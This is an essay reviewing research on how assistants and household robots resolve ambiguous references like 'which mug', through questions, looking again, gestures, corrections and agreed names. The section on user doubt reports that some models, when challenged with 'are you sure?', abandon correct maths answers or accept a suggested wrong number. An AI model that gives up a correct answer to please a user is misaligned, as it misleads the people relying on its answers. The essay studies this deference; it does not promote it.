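*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by thezvi, also lists a default to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This is a guideline, so users and developers can override it implicitly. A user who has told the robot to stop pestering them has probably overridden it.

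Stating an assumption is often a good compromise between asking and guessing silently. The robot says which mug it is taking and carries on unless the user objects. Whether this works depends on how often the user catches mistakes. In the earlier example, the model is right 77% of the time and an unnoticed mistake has a loss of 3. We can assume that a mistake the user catches has a loss of only 1, and that the statement itself has a loss of 0.1.

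In the puzzle study, people caught 22% of the wrong placements when the replies were vague. At that rate, stating the assumption has an expected loss of 0.69, no better than saying nothing. With precise descriptions and well-placed doubts, people caught 64%, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.50, the same as asking. The 64% rate is optimistic for a robot, because it wouldn't know which of its choices to express doubt about.

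## Choosing what to ask

A robot that can't tell which mug a person means may not need to ask, even when guessing is too risky. Suppose the person wants "the mug with the chip", but the robot can't see a chip on either mug from where it stands. The person could tell the robot which mug it is, but the robot could also move its camera to look for the chip.

### Looking before asking

*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes missing observations from unclear intent. An observation is missing when the evidence exists but the camera hasn't captured it, because something blocks the view, the print is too small or the object is out of frame. Intent is unclear when the robot can see everything relevant and still doesn't know what the person wants, so another camera angle won't help.

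Their robot arm carries a camera. After each picture, a vision-language model decides whether to move the camera and look again, ask the user, or commit to an object. They compared this system with three methods that kept the camera still, and ran each method once in each of nine tabletop scenes. The table shows how many targets each method found.

| Method | Evidence hidden or hard to read (5 scenes) | User's preference unknown (2 scenes) | Target out of view (2 scenes) |
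|---|---|---|---|
| Look again, and ask if necessary | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about one candidate at a time | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask the user to choose among candidates | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at once | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Asking worked whenever the target was in view, so looking again didn't improve accuracy in those seven scenes. It saved the user a question in five of them, but it was sometimes slow. The robot took 16 new views to find out which of two books with the same title was the first volume, when the user could probably have said "the left one". The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sensibly recommends asking when a targeted question would resolve the ambiguity with less time or effort than more sensing.

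Looking was essential only when the target was out of view, because the other methods could then offer only the wrong objects. Even then, the robot once needlessly asked a user who wanted digestive tablets about two other medicines it could see. The user repeated the name, and the robot went back to searching.

Moving the camera also improved the questions. With three medicine boxes on the table, a fixed-camera system asked whether the user meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". After moving its camera, the robot could read the labels and ask about the medicines by name. The user replied that they wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems. Liu and Yang count the ambiguity as resolved, but the reply seems to fit both the probiotic and the digestive tablets.

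The results come from one run per method in scenes chosen to need a closer look, so they can't show how often looking closer would help at home. *ActiveArena* (2026) tests similar skills, such as moving a camera or a held object to read the size label on a T-shirt. A closer look can also reveal an ambiguity. If a robot sees one mug and then finds another behind the kettle, it has a reason to ask which one the user means.

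### Using pointing and gaze

The person may already have shown which mug they mean by pointing or looking at it. Lu and colleagues tested their pointing system on a mobile robot, running each of eight tasks three times. The robot planned successfully in 11 of the 24 runs using language alone, 10 using pointing alone and 20 using both. When it had both cues and could also ask one yes/no question, it succeeded in 22, so combining the cues helped far more than the question did.

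Gestures may also help most when the words are unclear. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) found that adding gestures improved a model's choice of referent in the stretches of speech where the model was least certain. But according to *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026), most multimodal models were trained on few examples of pointing and have no dedicated way to process hand positions. The paper addresses this by giving the model the positions of the user's hand joints as a separate input.

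Gaze alone is quite unreliable. Zhang, Todi and colleagues (2026), in *Gazeify Then Voiceify*, had 23 people select objects in a mock coffee shop by looking at them and pressing a button. They wore a headset that stood in for smart glasses without a display. The system outlined the right object in 53% of 828 attempts. The strict scoring counted 91 attempts as failures in which the outline covered only part of the right object. But the system outlined a different object in 107 attempts and background, such as a wall or tabletop, in 136. It was less accurate with small objects and in cluttered scenes.

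In *Leveraging Pronoun Disambiguation in Multimodal Interaction for Contextual Understanding*, Septon, Leclercq and Dumas (2025) recorded users' gaze throughout each question and gave GPT-4o a picture with a heatmap of where the user had looked. The model correctly interpreted 22 of 30 ambiguous questions, but only five people took part. Processing took about ten seconds per question, longer than most people need to say which object they mean.

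A glance or a pointing finger often makes one mug more likely without ruling out all the others, and this affects which question the robot should ask.

### How much a question tells the robot

Robotics researchers have long used information theory to choose questions, as Tellex, Thaker and colleagues did in *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*. The information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy that remains after the answer:

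gain = *H*(before) − Σₐ P(*a*) × *H*(after answer *a*)

Suppose the user could mean any of four equally likely mugs, two of them blue, so the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "Is it blue?" leaves two mugs whatever the answer, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking "This one?" identifies the mug a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three mugs, which is 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

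Now suppose the person glanced at one of the blue mugs, which raises its probability to 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for the other three. The table compares the questions in both situations.

| | Four equally likely mugs | One mug at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from "Is it blue?" | 1.00 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Gain from "This one?" about the likeliest mug | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Average questions needed, splitting the mugs two and two first | 2.00 | 2.00 |
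| Average questions needed, offering one mug at a time | 2.25 | 1.33 |

The colour question becomes less useful because the robot can already predict the answer, which is "yes" with a probability of 87%. With four mugs, offering the most likely one becomes the better choice once its probability passes 40%.

The calculation gives one reason people tend to make a restricted offer, such as "the blue one?", when they have a guess. It assumes that a person who rejects the offer will say only "no", but people often say "no, the red one", which identifies the mug at once.

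Asking "Which one?" can get more information than any yes/no question, since a complete answer removes all the uncertainty. But the person has to work out what sets their mug apart, and the robot has to understand the description.

Information gain is also a poor guide when the robot can ask only one question, as in the system by Lu and colleagues. That system estimates how likely it is to choose correctly after each possible answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. By this measure, the two questions about the mugs are equally good. Either one raises the chance of choosing correctly to 50% if the mugs are equally likely, and to 87% if one mug was already 80% likely to be the right one.

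If the robot can ask only one question, it needs to ask one that separates the leading candidates. In one run, two bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. After the system dropped the other candidates and rescaled these probabilities, the likelier bottle had a 57% chance of being the right one. A question that distinguished the two bottles was therefore worth asking unless the penalty for asking it exceeded 43% of the reward for success.

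### Questions people can answer easily

*Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Briggs and colleagues, 2021) studied what people ask when they take the role of a robot. Twenty-two people steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft to put away tools with invented names, such as "temporal emitter", and could type questions to a commander. Half of their utterances were questions with words such as "what" or "which", 15% were yes/no questions and 3% offered a list of options. They needed an average of 1.72 questions to resolve an ambiguity.

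This need not conflict with the preference for offering a guess, because someone who has never seen a temporal emitter has no guess to offer. People asked about colour more than any other feature, although only half of the tools varied in colour. They may have found colour easier to talk about, even when it was less informative.

In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose questions by both information gain and how easily a person can answer. Their system lists each candidate's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustration, and asks about the attribute with the highest gain. When attributes tie, it picks the one people find easiest to recall.

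The ranking of attributes comes from 1,200 people who looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ordered the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text came first for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and bins, and shape for stuffed toys. Size came last for everything. If two equally likely mugs differ in both colour and size, asking about either gains 1 bit, so the robot follows the ranking and asks about colour. With only two equally likely candidates, all the attributes that distinguish them tie, so the ranking always decides which one the robot asks about.

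The researchers compared three ways of writing the first question, all using Gemini 3.0 Pro. People answered the questions for photographed scenes and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer.

| Method | Example for a shelf of books | Target identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks freely | Mentions one book by its subject, then asks which to bring | 79.4% | 2.67 |
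| The model picks one attribute | "Which color book would you like?" | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with ease as the tie-breaker | "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Two of the example questions ask about colour and differ only in whether they list the choices, so some of the benefit may come from the list. The researchers didn't test information gain without the ease ranking, so the results don't show how much the ranking helped. They also used only scenes where one good question was enough, and excluded objects that the model had failed to detect. The results therefore don't cover cases such as a robot that missed the white mug, which would offer the person only red or orange.

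The system also treats all candidates as equally likely, so it would ask about colour even if the person were pointing straight at one of the mugs.

*Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) describes INGRESS, an earlier robot system that did offer guesses. It generated a description of each candidate object and compared it with what the user had said. If several candidates remained, the robot pointed at one and asked a question such as "do you mean this blue plastic bottle?" When an object's own features didn't set it apart, the question described its position.

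They tested this with two groups of eight people. In the first, the robot's questions included specific descriptions, and people could correct it in their own words. In the second, the robot pointed and asked only "do you mean this object?", and people could only say yes or no. The robot needed an average of 1.16 questions in the first group and 1.91 in the second. Its first guess was always wrong because the experimenters had told people to choose something else, so the first group's average means that one wrong guess was usually enough to get a useful correction. The study doesn't show whether the questions or the permitted answers mattered more, because the groups differed in both.

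About 79% of the corrections mirrored the robot's wording. If the robot asked about the apple "on the bottom right", the person might say "no, the apple on the top left". A few people said they wouldn't have described the object that way otherwise. An assistant could use this by asking in terms it can match to the picture.

### When a model has to ask for everything

Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, varied how much a model learned before it had to ask. The model saw a numbered grid of pictures and had to find the ones that a partner, the director, had in mind. There were four sets of pictures, consisting of 13 dogs, 13 baskets, another 18 baskets and 12 tangrams. The descriptions came from 48 conversations between people playing the same kind of game, and GPT-5.4 played the director when the model asked something. Wang and Rambow used four protocols:

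- In Static, the model got a person's full description and couldn't ask anything.
- In Full, it got the same description and could ask questions.
- In Partial, it got one uninformative detail and had to ask for the rest.
- In None, it got no description and could ask only yes/no questions.

The table shows how often each model chose the right picture.

| Model | Static | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
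| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 90% | 89% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 69% | 66% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68% | 65% | 55% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56% | 60% | 58% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 49% | 51% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 48% | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 34% | 35% | 35% | 22% |

The people in the original conversations chose correctly about 97% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because Wang and Rambow kept only conversations with high scores. The people could also talk freely, so their task doesn't exactly match any of the protocols. Gemini 3.1 Pro equalled their accuracy once, on the set of 13 baskets in Partial. All eight models came out by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

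Seven of the eight models did better when they could ask about a full description, though usually by only a few points. In Partial, half of the models did at least slightly better than in Static, despite starting with almost no information. So some models can get missing information by asking, as long as the director can reply in words.

Every model did worst in the None condition. The limit of ten turns per exchange doesn't fully explain this, because even five well-chosen yes/no questions can in principle separate 32 pictures. To do this, a model has to find a feature that divides the pictures, judge correctly which ones have it, and keep track of the earlier answers. One mistake can rule out the right picture. A model that handles each question correctly 90% of the time will get through four in a row only 66% of the time.

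Some models may also have stopped asking too soon. Their stated confidence was often higher than their accuracy, especially in Partial and None. GPT-5.4 Mini consistently asked the fewest questions and did little better than chance in None. But asking more questions didn't guarantee higher accuracy, since Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than GPT-5.5 and was slightly less accurate in None.

GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it reasons before answering by default, while GPT-5.4 doesn't. When Wang and Rambow turned reasoning on for GPT-5.4 in the tangram task, its accuracy hardly changed in Static but rose from 52% to 61% in Full. They didn't report the same comparison for None.

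The tangrams also produced an exception, since GPT-5.5 did about 17 points better on them in None than in Static. It may have been worse at interpreting people's descriptions of the figures than at interpreting answers to its own questions.

The pattern was similar in further tests. With pictures of faces, average accuracy was 49% in Static, 48% in Full, 42% in Partial and 31% in None. Replacing GPT-5.4 as the director in Full and Partial hardly changed the ranking of the models. In the main tests, the models revised an earlier choice only 49 times, and never in None. Of those revisions, 26 corrected a wrong choice.

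Wang and Rambow note that the design can't separate poor questions from poor use of the answers. The None condition also changes two things, since it both removes the description and limits the answers to "yes", "no" and "unclear". The limited answers may have contributed as much to the drop as the models' questions. For the robot at the table, the safer choice is to build on what the person has already said and let them answer in their own words.

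### Alternatives to a question

An assistant can also do things that are rare in ordinary talk, such as outlining both mugs on a phone's screen and letting the user tap one. This is better than a question when the user is already looking at the screen and the difference is hard to describe, for example because one mug has a slightly thinner handle. The user needs only one tap, however many candidates are outlined.

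Outlining the candidates doesn't help a blind user or someone wearing glasses without a display. Many participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they would like to see their selection on a phone or watch, but the researchers didn't test this. Models also often leave some candidates out, so the user needs a way to choose an object the assistant hasn't outlined.

When the user wants information, the assistant can answer for every candidate. For the two medicine bottles, it could say that the tall one is 200 milligrams and the short one is 500. This is better than asking a question when there are only a few candidates and the answers are short. It also tells a blind user that there are two bottles, and describes them in a way the user can check by touch. With twelve spice jars, the assistant should ask which one the user means.

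An assistant can name the object it assumes the user means while answering or acting, as in "the blue mug is clean". This is better than asking a question when one candidate is clearly the most likely, the user can check the name, and a mistake is easy to undo.

Zhang and colleagues' system did this by describing each selected object aloud. Their figures imply that participants noticed about 84% of the wrong selections. Many of these errors were easy to catch because the system had selected something like a wall. Participants also rejected about 19% of the correct selections, which led to unnecessary corrections.

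At these rates, naming has an expected loss of about 0.40 in the earlier example of a model that is right 77% of the time, compared with 0.5 for asking. If each unnecessary correction is as much trouble as a question, the loss for naming rises to about 0.48, so naming is barely better.

The name also has to fit only one object. In 88 cases, Zhang and colleagues' system gave a position that didn't single out the object, such as "the pumpkin in front of the black cup" when three pumpkins were in front of it. A user who heard that might well say yes to the wrong pumpkin.

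## Taking up answers and corrections

When the robot asks "which mug?" and the person says "the left one", the answer by itself names neither an action nor an object. The robot has to combine it with the earlier request to take something, its own question, and the two mugs it found. If it has kept only the latest message, "the left one" could also refer to a drawer.

Different replies depend on different parts of that record:

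| What the person says | What the robot must have kept | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The left one", after "which mug?" | The request, both mugs and where the person is | Take the mug on the person's left |
| "Yeah", after "the blue one?" | Which mug it offered | Take that mug |
| "No", after "the blue one?" | Which mug it offered and what else was possible | Remove the blue mug from the candidates |
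| "No, the other one", after it picks up a mug | The request and which mug it took | Put that mug back and take the other |
| "No, I mean the bowl" | The request | Drop both mugs and search the scene again |

The last reply brings in an object that was never a candidate, so the robot can't handle every answer by crossing items off its list. It also has to keep a record of what it crossed off, or it may offer the blue mug again two turns later. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes this kind of record for pairs who are naming abstract figures, with separate sets for the names they have settled on, those they are still negotiating and those they have ruled out. With mugs, a rejection should normally expire with the request, since someone who didn't want the blue mug for tea may still want it washed afterwards.

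### Answers in a virtual shop

In *'What are you referring to?'*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could use the answers to clarification requests. They took their examples from SIMMC 2.0, a collection of dialogues between customers and an assistant in virtual clothes and furniture shops. The scenes contain 28 objects on average and up to 141. About one in ten of the assistant's turns asks what the customer meant. In one dialogue, the customer asks the size of "that sweater", the assistant asks "The black one?", and the customer says "Yes exactly", which doesn't identify the sweater without the earlier turns.

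The four models were competition entries built on small language models such as GPT-2 and BART, so they are mainly of historical interest. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues scored each model's choice of objects after the ambiguous request and again after the customer's answer. The simplest model did 20% worse after the answer, apparently because it couldn't carry information from one turn to the next. The other three improved by 4% to 11%. The table gives the F1 scores of the two models that processed the objects' appearance, listed by the systems they were built on.

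| What the answer relied on | LXMERT, before and after | BART, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A property, such as "the red jacket" | 65 → 69 | 68 → 76 |
| The conversation, such as "the one you recommended" | 82 → 85 | 67 → 76 |
| A position or neighbour, such as "the left shirt" | 63 → 65 | 67 → 73 |

The BART model gained the most from every kind of answer. It had been trained to predict each object's attributes, so it had separate information about colour, type and position to match against what the customer said. Answers about position were the hardest for both models.

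The models scored surprisingly high before receiving the answer, given that the requests were supposed to be ambiguous. Where the answer relied on the conversation, LXMERT already scored 82, and the researchers suggest that it may not have needed to ask. The scores after the answer were also close to the models' averages over all turns, so many of the remaining errors probably came from the crowded scenes and not from the answers. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) uses an updated version of this material with the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

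### Correcting a robot's choice of block

To interpret a correction after a wrong action, an assistant also needs a record of the action itself. Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, collected such corrections, known as third-position repairs. Online workers told a simulated robot which of ten blocks to move and where to put it. The blocks had no markings, so even careful descriptions could fail. When the robot pointed at the wrong block or place, the worker corrected it. The resulting dataset, BlockWorld-Repairs, has 795 dialogues with 1,264 corrections.

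If the worker says "the block to the right", it means to the right of where the robot is pointing. A model therefore needs the instruction, the wrong choice and the correction together. The researchers also had 22 people play the robot and compared them with three models on the same dialogues. The table shows how often each chose the correct block.

| | From the instruction alone | After a wrong choice and a correction |
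|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, fine-tuned | 16% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 26% | 50% |
| Idefics2 8B, fine-tuned | 21% | 43% |

The corrections helped the models a great deal, though all three still did worse than people. People reached only 75%, perhaps partly because the workers who gave the corrections never found out when they had been unclear. The simulated robot went to the right block after any correction, however vague.

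The results were different when the models had to choose where to put the block. After a correction, GPT-4o's average error fell from 4.3 block lengths to 2.6, slightly better than people's 2.8. The two fine-tuned models didn't improve. They had learned mostly to find objects, and an empty place on a table has no outline to look for. In a sample of 50 dialogues, the models usually handled "left" and "above" correctly but had trouble with rows and columns. Idefics2 also tended to overcorrect, choosing a place on the far right when told "right".

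Fine-tuning greatly improved the models' choice of block. On the full set of corrections, LLaVA started at 13% and Idefics2 at 0%. Training on single instructions raised this only to 18% and 21%, so learning to follow instructions helped little with corrections. Training on both kinds of dialogue raised it to 44% and 26%, but it also rewarded the models for reproducing the robot's wrong choice midway through each dialogue. When the researchers rewarded only the final choice, the scores rose to 54% and 47%.

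Newer models have had mixed results using the answers to their own questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them well in Wang and Rambow's picture-matching game, but Qwen2.5-VL 72B gained nothing from them in the colour-grid game. Neither game had a user correcting a visible action, so neither shows how a current model would react to a correction like "no, to the right".

### When the user only expresses doubt

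"No, the blue one" tells the robot what to do next. A user may also just say "are you sure?", which leaves the robot to decide whether it has made a mistake. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how five models react to such doubts, using word problems in maths. They gave each model 2,511 problems with a solution and 2,600 without one, such as a question about rows that each hold minus six crayons. They then challenged every answer in three ways, whether or not it was right:

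- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that 12 is correct?", with whatever number the model had given
- "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was never the right answer to a solvable problem

The table shows the results for the solvable problems. The ranges cover the three challenges.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99% | about 5–10% |
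| Phi-4 | 97% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 95% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek readily changed both, which does more harm than good in a model that is usually right. Out of 100 solvable problems, "Are you sure?" would make it drop about 41 right answers and correct about three wrong ones. The percentages in the last column are rough because Claude, for example, had only about 50 wrong answers to correct.

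Every model gave a number for the unsolvable problems more than half the time. Some models corrected some of their answers when the user expressed doubt. After the first two challenges, Claude withdrew 34% to 46% of these answers and replied, in effect, that the question had no solution. When the user suggested 36, Claude did this only 13% of the time, and it answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems. GPT-4o hardly ever adopted the suggestion.

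An unsolvable maths problem is like "take that mug" in that the right response is to point out that something is missing. Otherwise the comparison with reference is limited. The solution to a maths problem doesn't depend on what the user thinks it is, so a model should keep a right answer when the user doubts it. But users have the final say on what they meant, so if the person asks "shouldn't it be the striped one?", the robot should nearly always take the striped one. GPT-4o's firmness in the maths test would be a nuisance with the mugs. The experiment can't show whether the models would treat the two cases differently.

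A bare "are you sure?" is much stronger evidence of a mistake when it concerns a reference than when it concerns a maths answer, because the person knows which object they meant but may not know the right answer. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the person wants the striped mug, and reaches for it. If the person would say "are you sure?" 5% of the time when that was the right mug and 50% of the time when it was the wrong one, the question should lower the robot's estimate to 19%.

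Some challenges involve both a fact and what the user meant. When a blind user asks "are you sure it's 200 milligrams?", the number on the label is a fact, and the assistant should stand by it if it read the label correctly. But the user is the authority on which bottle she meant. A useful reply would confirm the number and say which bottle it came from.

### Noticing that the user is signalling trouble

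Lachenmaier and colleagues typed their challenges as plain sentences. In speech, a "huh?", a pause or a frown can signal a problem, and the trouble source can be something the assistant said. If the robot asks "the one by the kettle?" and the person says "what?", the robot has to recognize a request for repair and repeat its question.

Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a system to detect such requests in recordings of 19 Dutch pairs who were matching unfamiliar geometric objects face to face. Most of the requests were restricted offers, such as "with a sunshade?". The system combined the transcript and the audio with features that conversation analysts consider important, including repeated words, question forms, pitch, loudness and pauses.

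| Information the system used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sound | 71 |
| Words | 79 |
| Words and sound | 82 |
| Words, sound and the selected features | 95 |

Long pauses were among the most informative features. The few requests the full system missed tended to be short and flat in tone. One was "sorry again?", which a person would easily recognize as a request.

The score of 95 overstates what an assistant could achieve, for two reasons. The researchers used about as many ordinary stretches of talk as repair requests, whereas repair requests are much rarer in real conversation. The system also had access to what came next, including the other person's solution, but an assistant has to detect the request before then so that it can supply the solution itself. When the system had only the current stretch of talk, with or without what came before, its F1 was 82 to 84.

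*Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, July 2026) tested the earlier method on recordings with the natural mix of talk, then added measurements of both people's faces and bodies, such as frowns, gaze, head tilts, leaning and sudden stillness. The Dutch recordings, of the same kind of matching task, contained 378 repair requests, and the French video calls contained only 47. The F1 scores in the table give equal weight to repair requests and everything else, so a system that never detected a request would score about 50.

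| | Dutch, face to face | French, by video |
|---|---|---|
| Words and sound | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Face and body only | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Everything | 79.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, without training for the task | 54.1 | 35.4 |

With the natural mix, the system scored far below 95 using words and sound. Adding facial and body cues raised the score by about ten points in Dutch and four in French. False alarms fell in both languages. The system also missed fewer requests in Dutch, but its recall in French dropped from 68% to 54%, so an assistant using it would overlook more users who needed help. The size of the French changes is uncertain because there were so few French examples.

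The visual cues also helped to tell the types of request apart, raising F1 from 55 to 69 in French and from 65 to 68 in Dutch. The most useful cues in the French calls were mostly facial expressions early in the turn, while in the Dutch recordings they were leaning, turning and tilting the head later in the turn. The camera angles probably explain part of this difference, since the Dutch cameras captured more of the body. A phone pointed at two medicine bottles doesn't capture the user's face or body.

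### People repair less with machines

These recordings were of pairs of people talking to each other, and people may give a machine fewer signals. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people converse with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often replied oddly. Some read its replies on a screen, while others sat with a person who heard them through an earpiece and spoke them aloud. Within each group, the researchers told some participants in advance that a program was producing the words.

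People were less likely to start a repair when they knew the words came from a machine or when they were using the screen. They made the most effort when they faced a person and believed the words were that person's own. *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, LSE's summary of the research, says the person's presence made no difference, but the article's abstract reports both effects.

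This seems to conflict with the chatbot logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, in which users corrected or reworded their requests far more often than they did with a human assistant. Both findings can be true if chatbots cause more misunderstandings and users leave a larger share of them uncorrected. The situations also differed, since participants chatting with Cleverbot had nothing to gain from being understood, unlike someone who wants a particular mug.

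Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues that as AI takes over more communication, the main change is that people catch fewer misunderstandings, not that more occur. But the paper's evidence for how people treat machines is again the Cleverbot experiment, so it isn't independent support.

If users let misunderstandings pass, an assistant can't safely treat silence as agreement. When it names the wrong mug, for example, users who don't expect a machine to understand may say nothing and fetch the right one themselves.

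Recordings from homes show the work users do when they keep trying. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) recorded people using an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant, for a month at a time. *Talking with Alexa* (Reeves and Porcheron, 2018) reports that five households took part and produced hundreds of hours of audio. The recordings also captured what people said to each other before, during and after their requests, for example over a family dinner. Households often worked hard to fit the device into what they were doing and to deal with the problems it caused. Users therefore did most of the repair, since they had to find wording the device could handle.

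These devices had no cameras and predated assistants built on large language models, so the details may have changed. People also don't always make this effort. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2014 study of a museum guide robot, in which visitors lost interest when the robot failed to sort out communication problems quickly.

### Whether models keep agreed names

After a successful repair, two people may also have an agreed name for an object, such as "the chipped one", that they can use again later. Several recent experiments have tested whether models form these agreements, known as conceptual pacts.

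In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies playing a game with existing recordings of 42 human pairs playing it. Both players see the same 20 coloured tangrams. One describes a highlighted piece, the other has to find it, and they swap roles after each success. The models kept the whole history of the game, including the pictures.

| | People | GPT-5 |
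|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns needed per correct guess, first 20 rounds | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Turns needed per correct guess, whole session | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Average words per round, both players | 21 | 129 |
| Content words near the end, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

People talked back and forth at first and then settled on short names such as "the batman". GPT-5 described a piece as a "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", and its descriptions were almost as long at the end as at the beginning. Two models worked together well enough this way and needed fewer turns than people did. A person would find the descriptions tiring, because GPT-5 averaged about 59 words a turn, which would take over 20 seconds to say aloud.

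The models used the same words as their partners because two copies of the same model tend to describe a shape in the same way, at length, whether or not they have talked to each other. To check whether shared wording reflected agreement, Wang and colleagues made false pairs by combining one player's descriptions of a piece with those of a player from a different game. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained shared wording, while in false pairs this was rare. For GPT-5, the figure was about 98% in both real and false pairs.

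The models had no instruction to be brief, but neither did the people. The models also had less opportunity to shorten their descriptions. A session ended as soon as one of them revealed a piece's hidden label, so they referred to each piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people already used shorter descriptions the second time they referred to a piece. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) suggests that shortening descriptions depends on training, since models formed short names when researchers rewarded them for brevity as well as success.

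For a household robot, understanding the user's short names matters more than inventing its own. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and Boyce, 2025) tested whether models could pick the right figure from descriptions recorded in earlier games between people. The models did better than chance but much worse than people when they lacked the relevant earlier rounds. Their accuracy rose sharply over the game when they had those rounds. So a model can often use the record of how a figure came to be called "the ice skater" to understand that name.

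Other results are less encouraging. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment in which models failed to keep track of agreed names from one turn to the next or to shorten their own. Wang and colleagues cite another in which models that only listened in on a pair couldn't follow the names the pair was developing. That test is a little harsh, since overhearing is harder for people too.

A robot that lives with several people also has to remember who uses which name for an object. If one person calls the chipped mug "the survivor", the robot should understand the name from that person but give a guest a fuller description. GPT-5's long descriptions would suit the guest, but they would not help when the owner says "take the survivor" and the robot no longer has the conversation in which the mug got its name.

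## Training and building assistants that repair

Models often detect both mugs but don't ask which one the person means, and when they do ask, they don't always use the answer well. Training may explain part of this. Once a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to produce the kind that a person or another model preferred.

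### What preference training does to questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, first measured how much less grounding models do than people. They took 300 conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. They cut each conversation off before one of that person's turns and had GPT-3.5 write the turn instead. GPT-4 then labelled three kinds of grounding act in the human and generated messages: clarification requests, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

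On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these acts. The English teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and the model in 0.6%. In the other two settings the model never asked, though people seldom did either (3.1% and 0.3%). The size of the gap probably depends a lot on the task. In the later study behind the Rifts benchmark, human assistants asked for clarification no more often than chatbots did in other conversations.

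To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues put Mistral 7B through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, saving ten versions of the model at each stage. They checked whether each version used grounding acts at the same points as the human supporters. Supervised fine-tuning made no measurable difference, but agreement with the humans tended to fall during preference training. The finished model asked for clarification in 0.9% of its messages, compared with 0.5% before preference training, so its timing got worse, not its frequency. In a set of Llama 7B models trained on human preferences, both the frequency and the timing of grounding acts got worse.

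One possible reason is that in UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference dataset used for Mistral, only 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

An instruction to ask questions when necessary raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. The model made few clarification requests, and their timing matched the humans' slightly worse than chance.

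### Why an answer beats a question

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests how preference data could discourage questions. Raters usually compare two replies without seeing what happens next. An answer looks complete even if it presumes too much, while a question hasn't yet given the user any information. A rater who compares "The blue mug is clean" with "Which mug do you mean?" can't see that the question would have led to an answer about the right mug.

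They present this as speculation, and the Mistral results don't test it directly. If it is right, preference training should also encourage questions when the data favour them, as it did when Ellinger and Groh trained Llama 3.1 8B. So the problem is probably what the preferences reward rather than preference training itself.

### Examples of good questions

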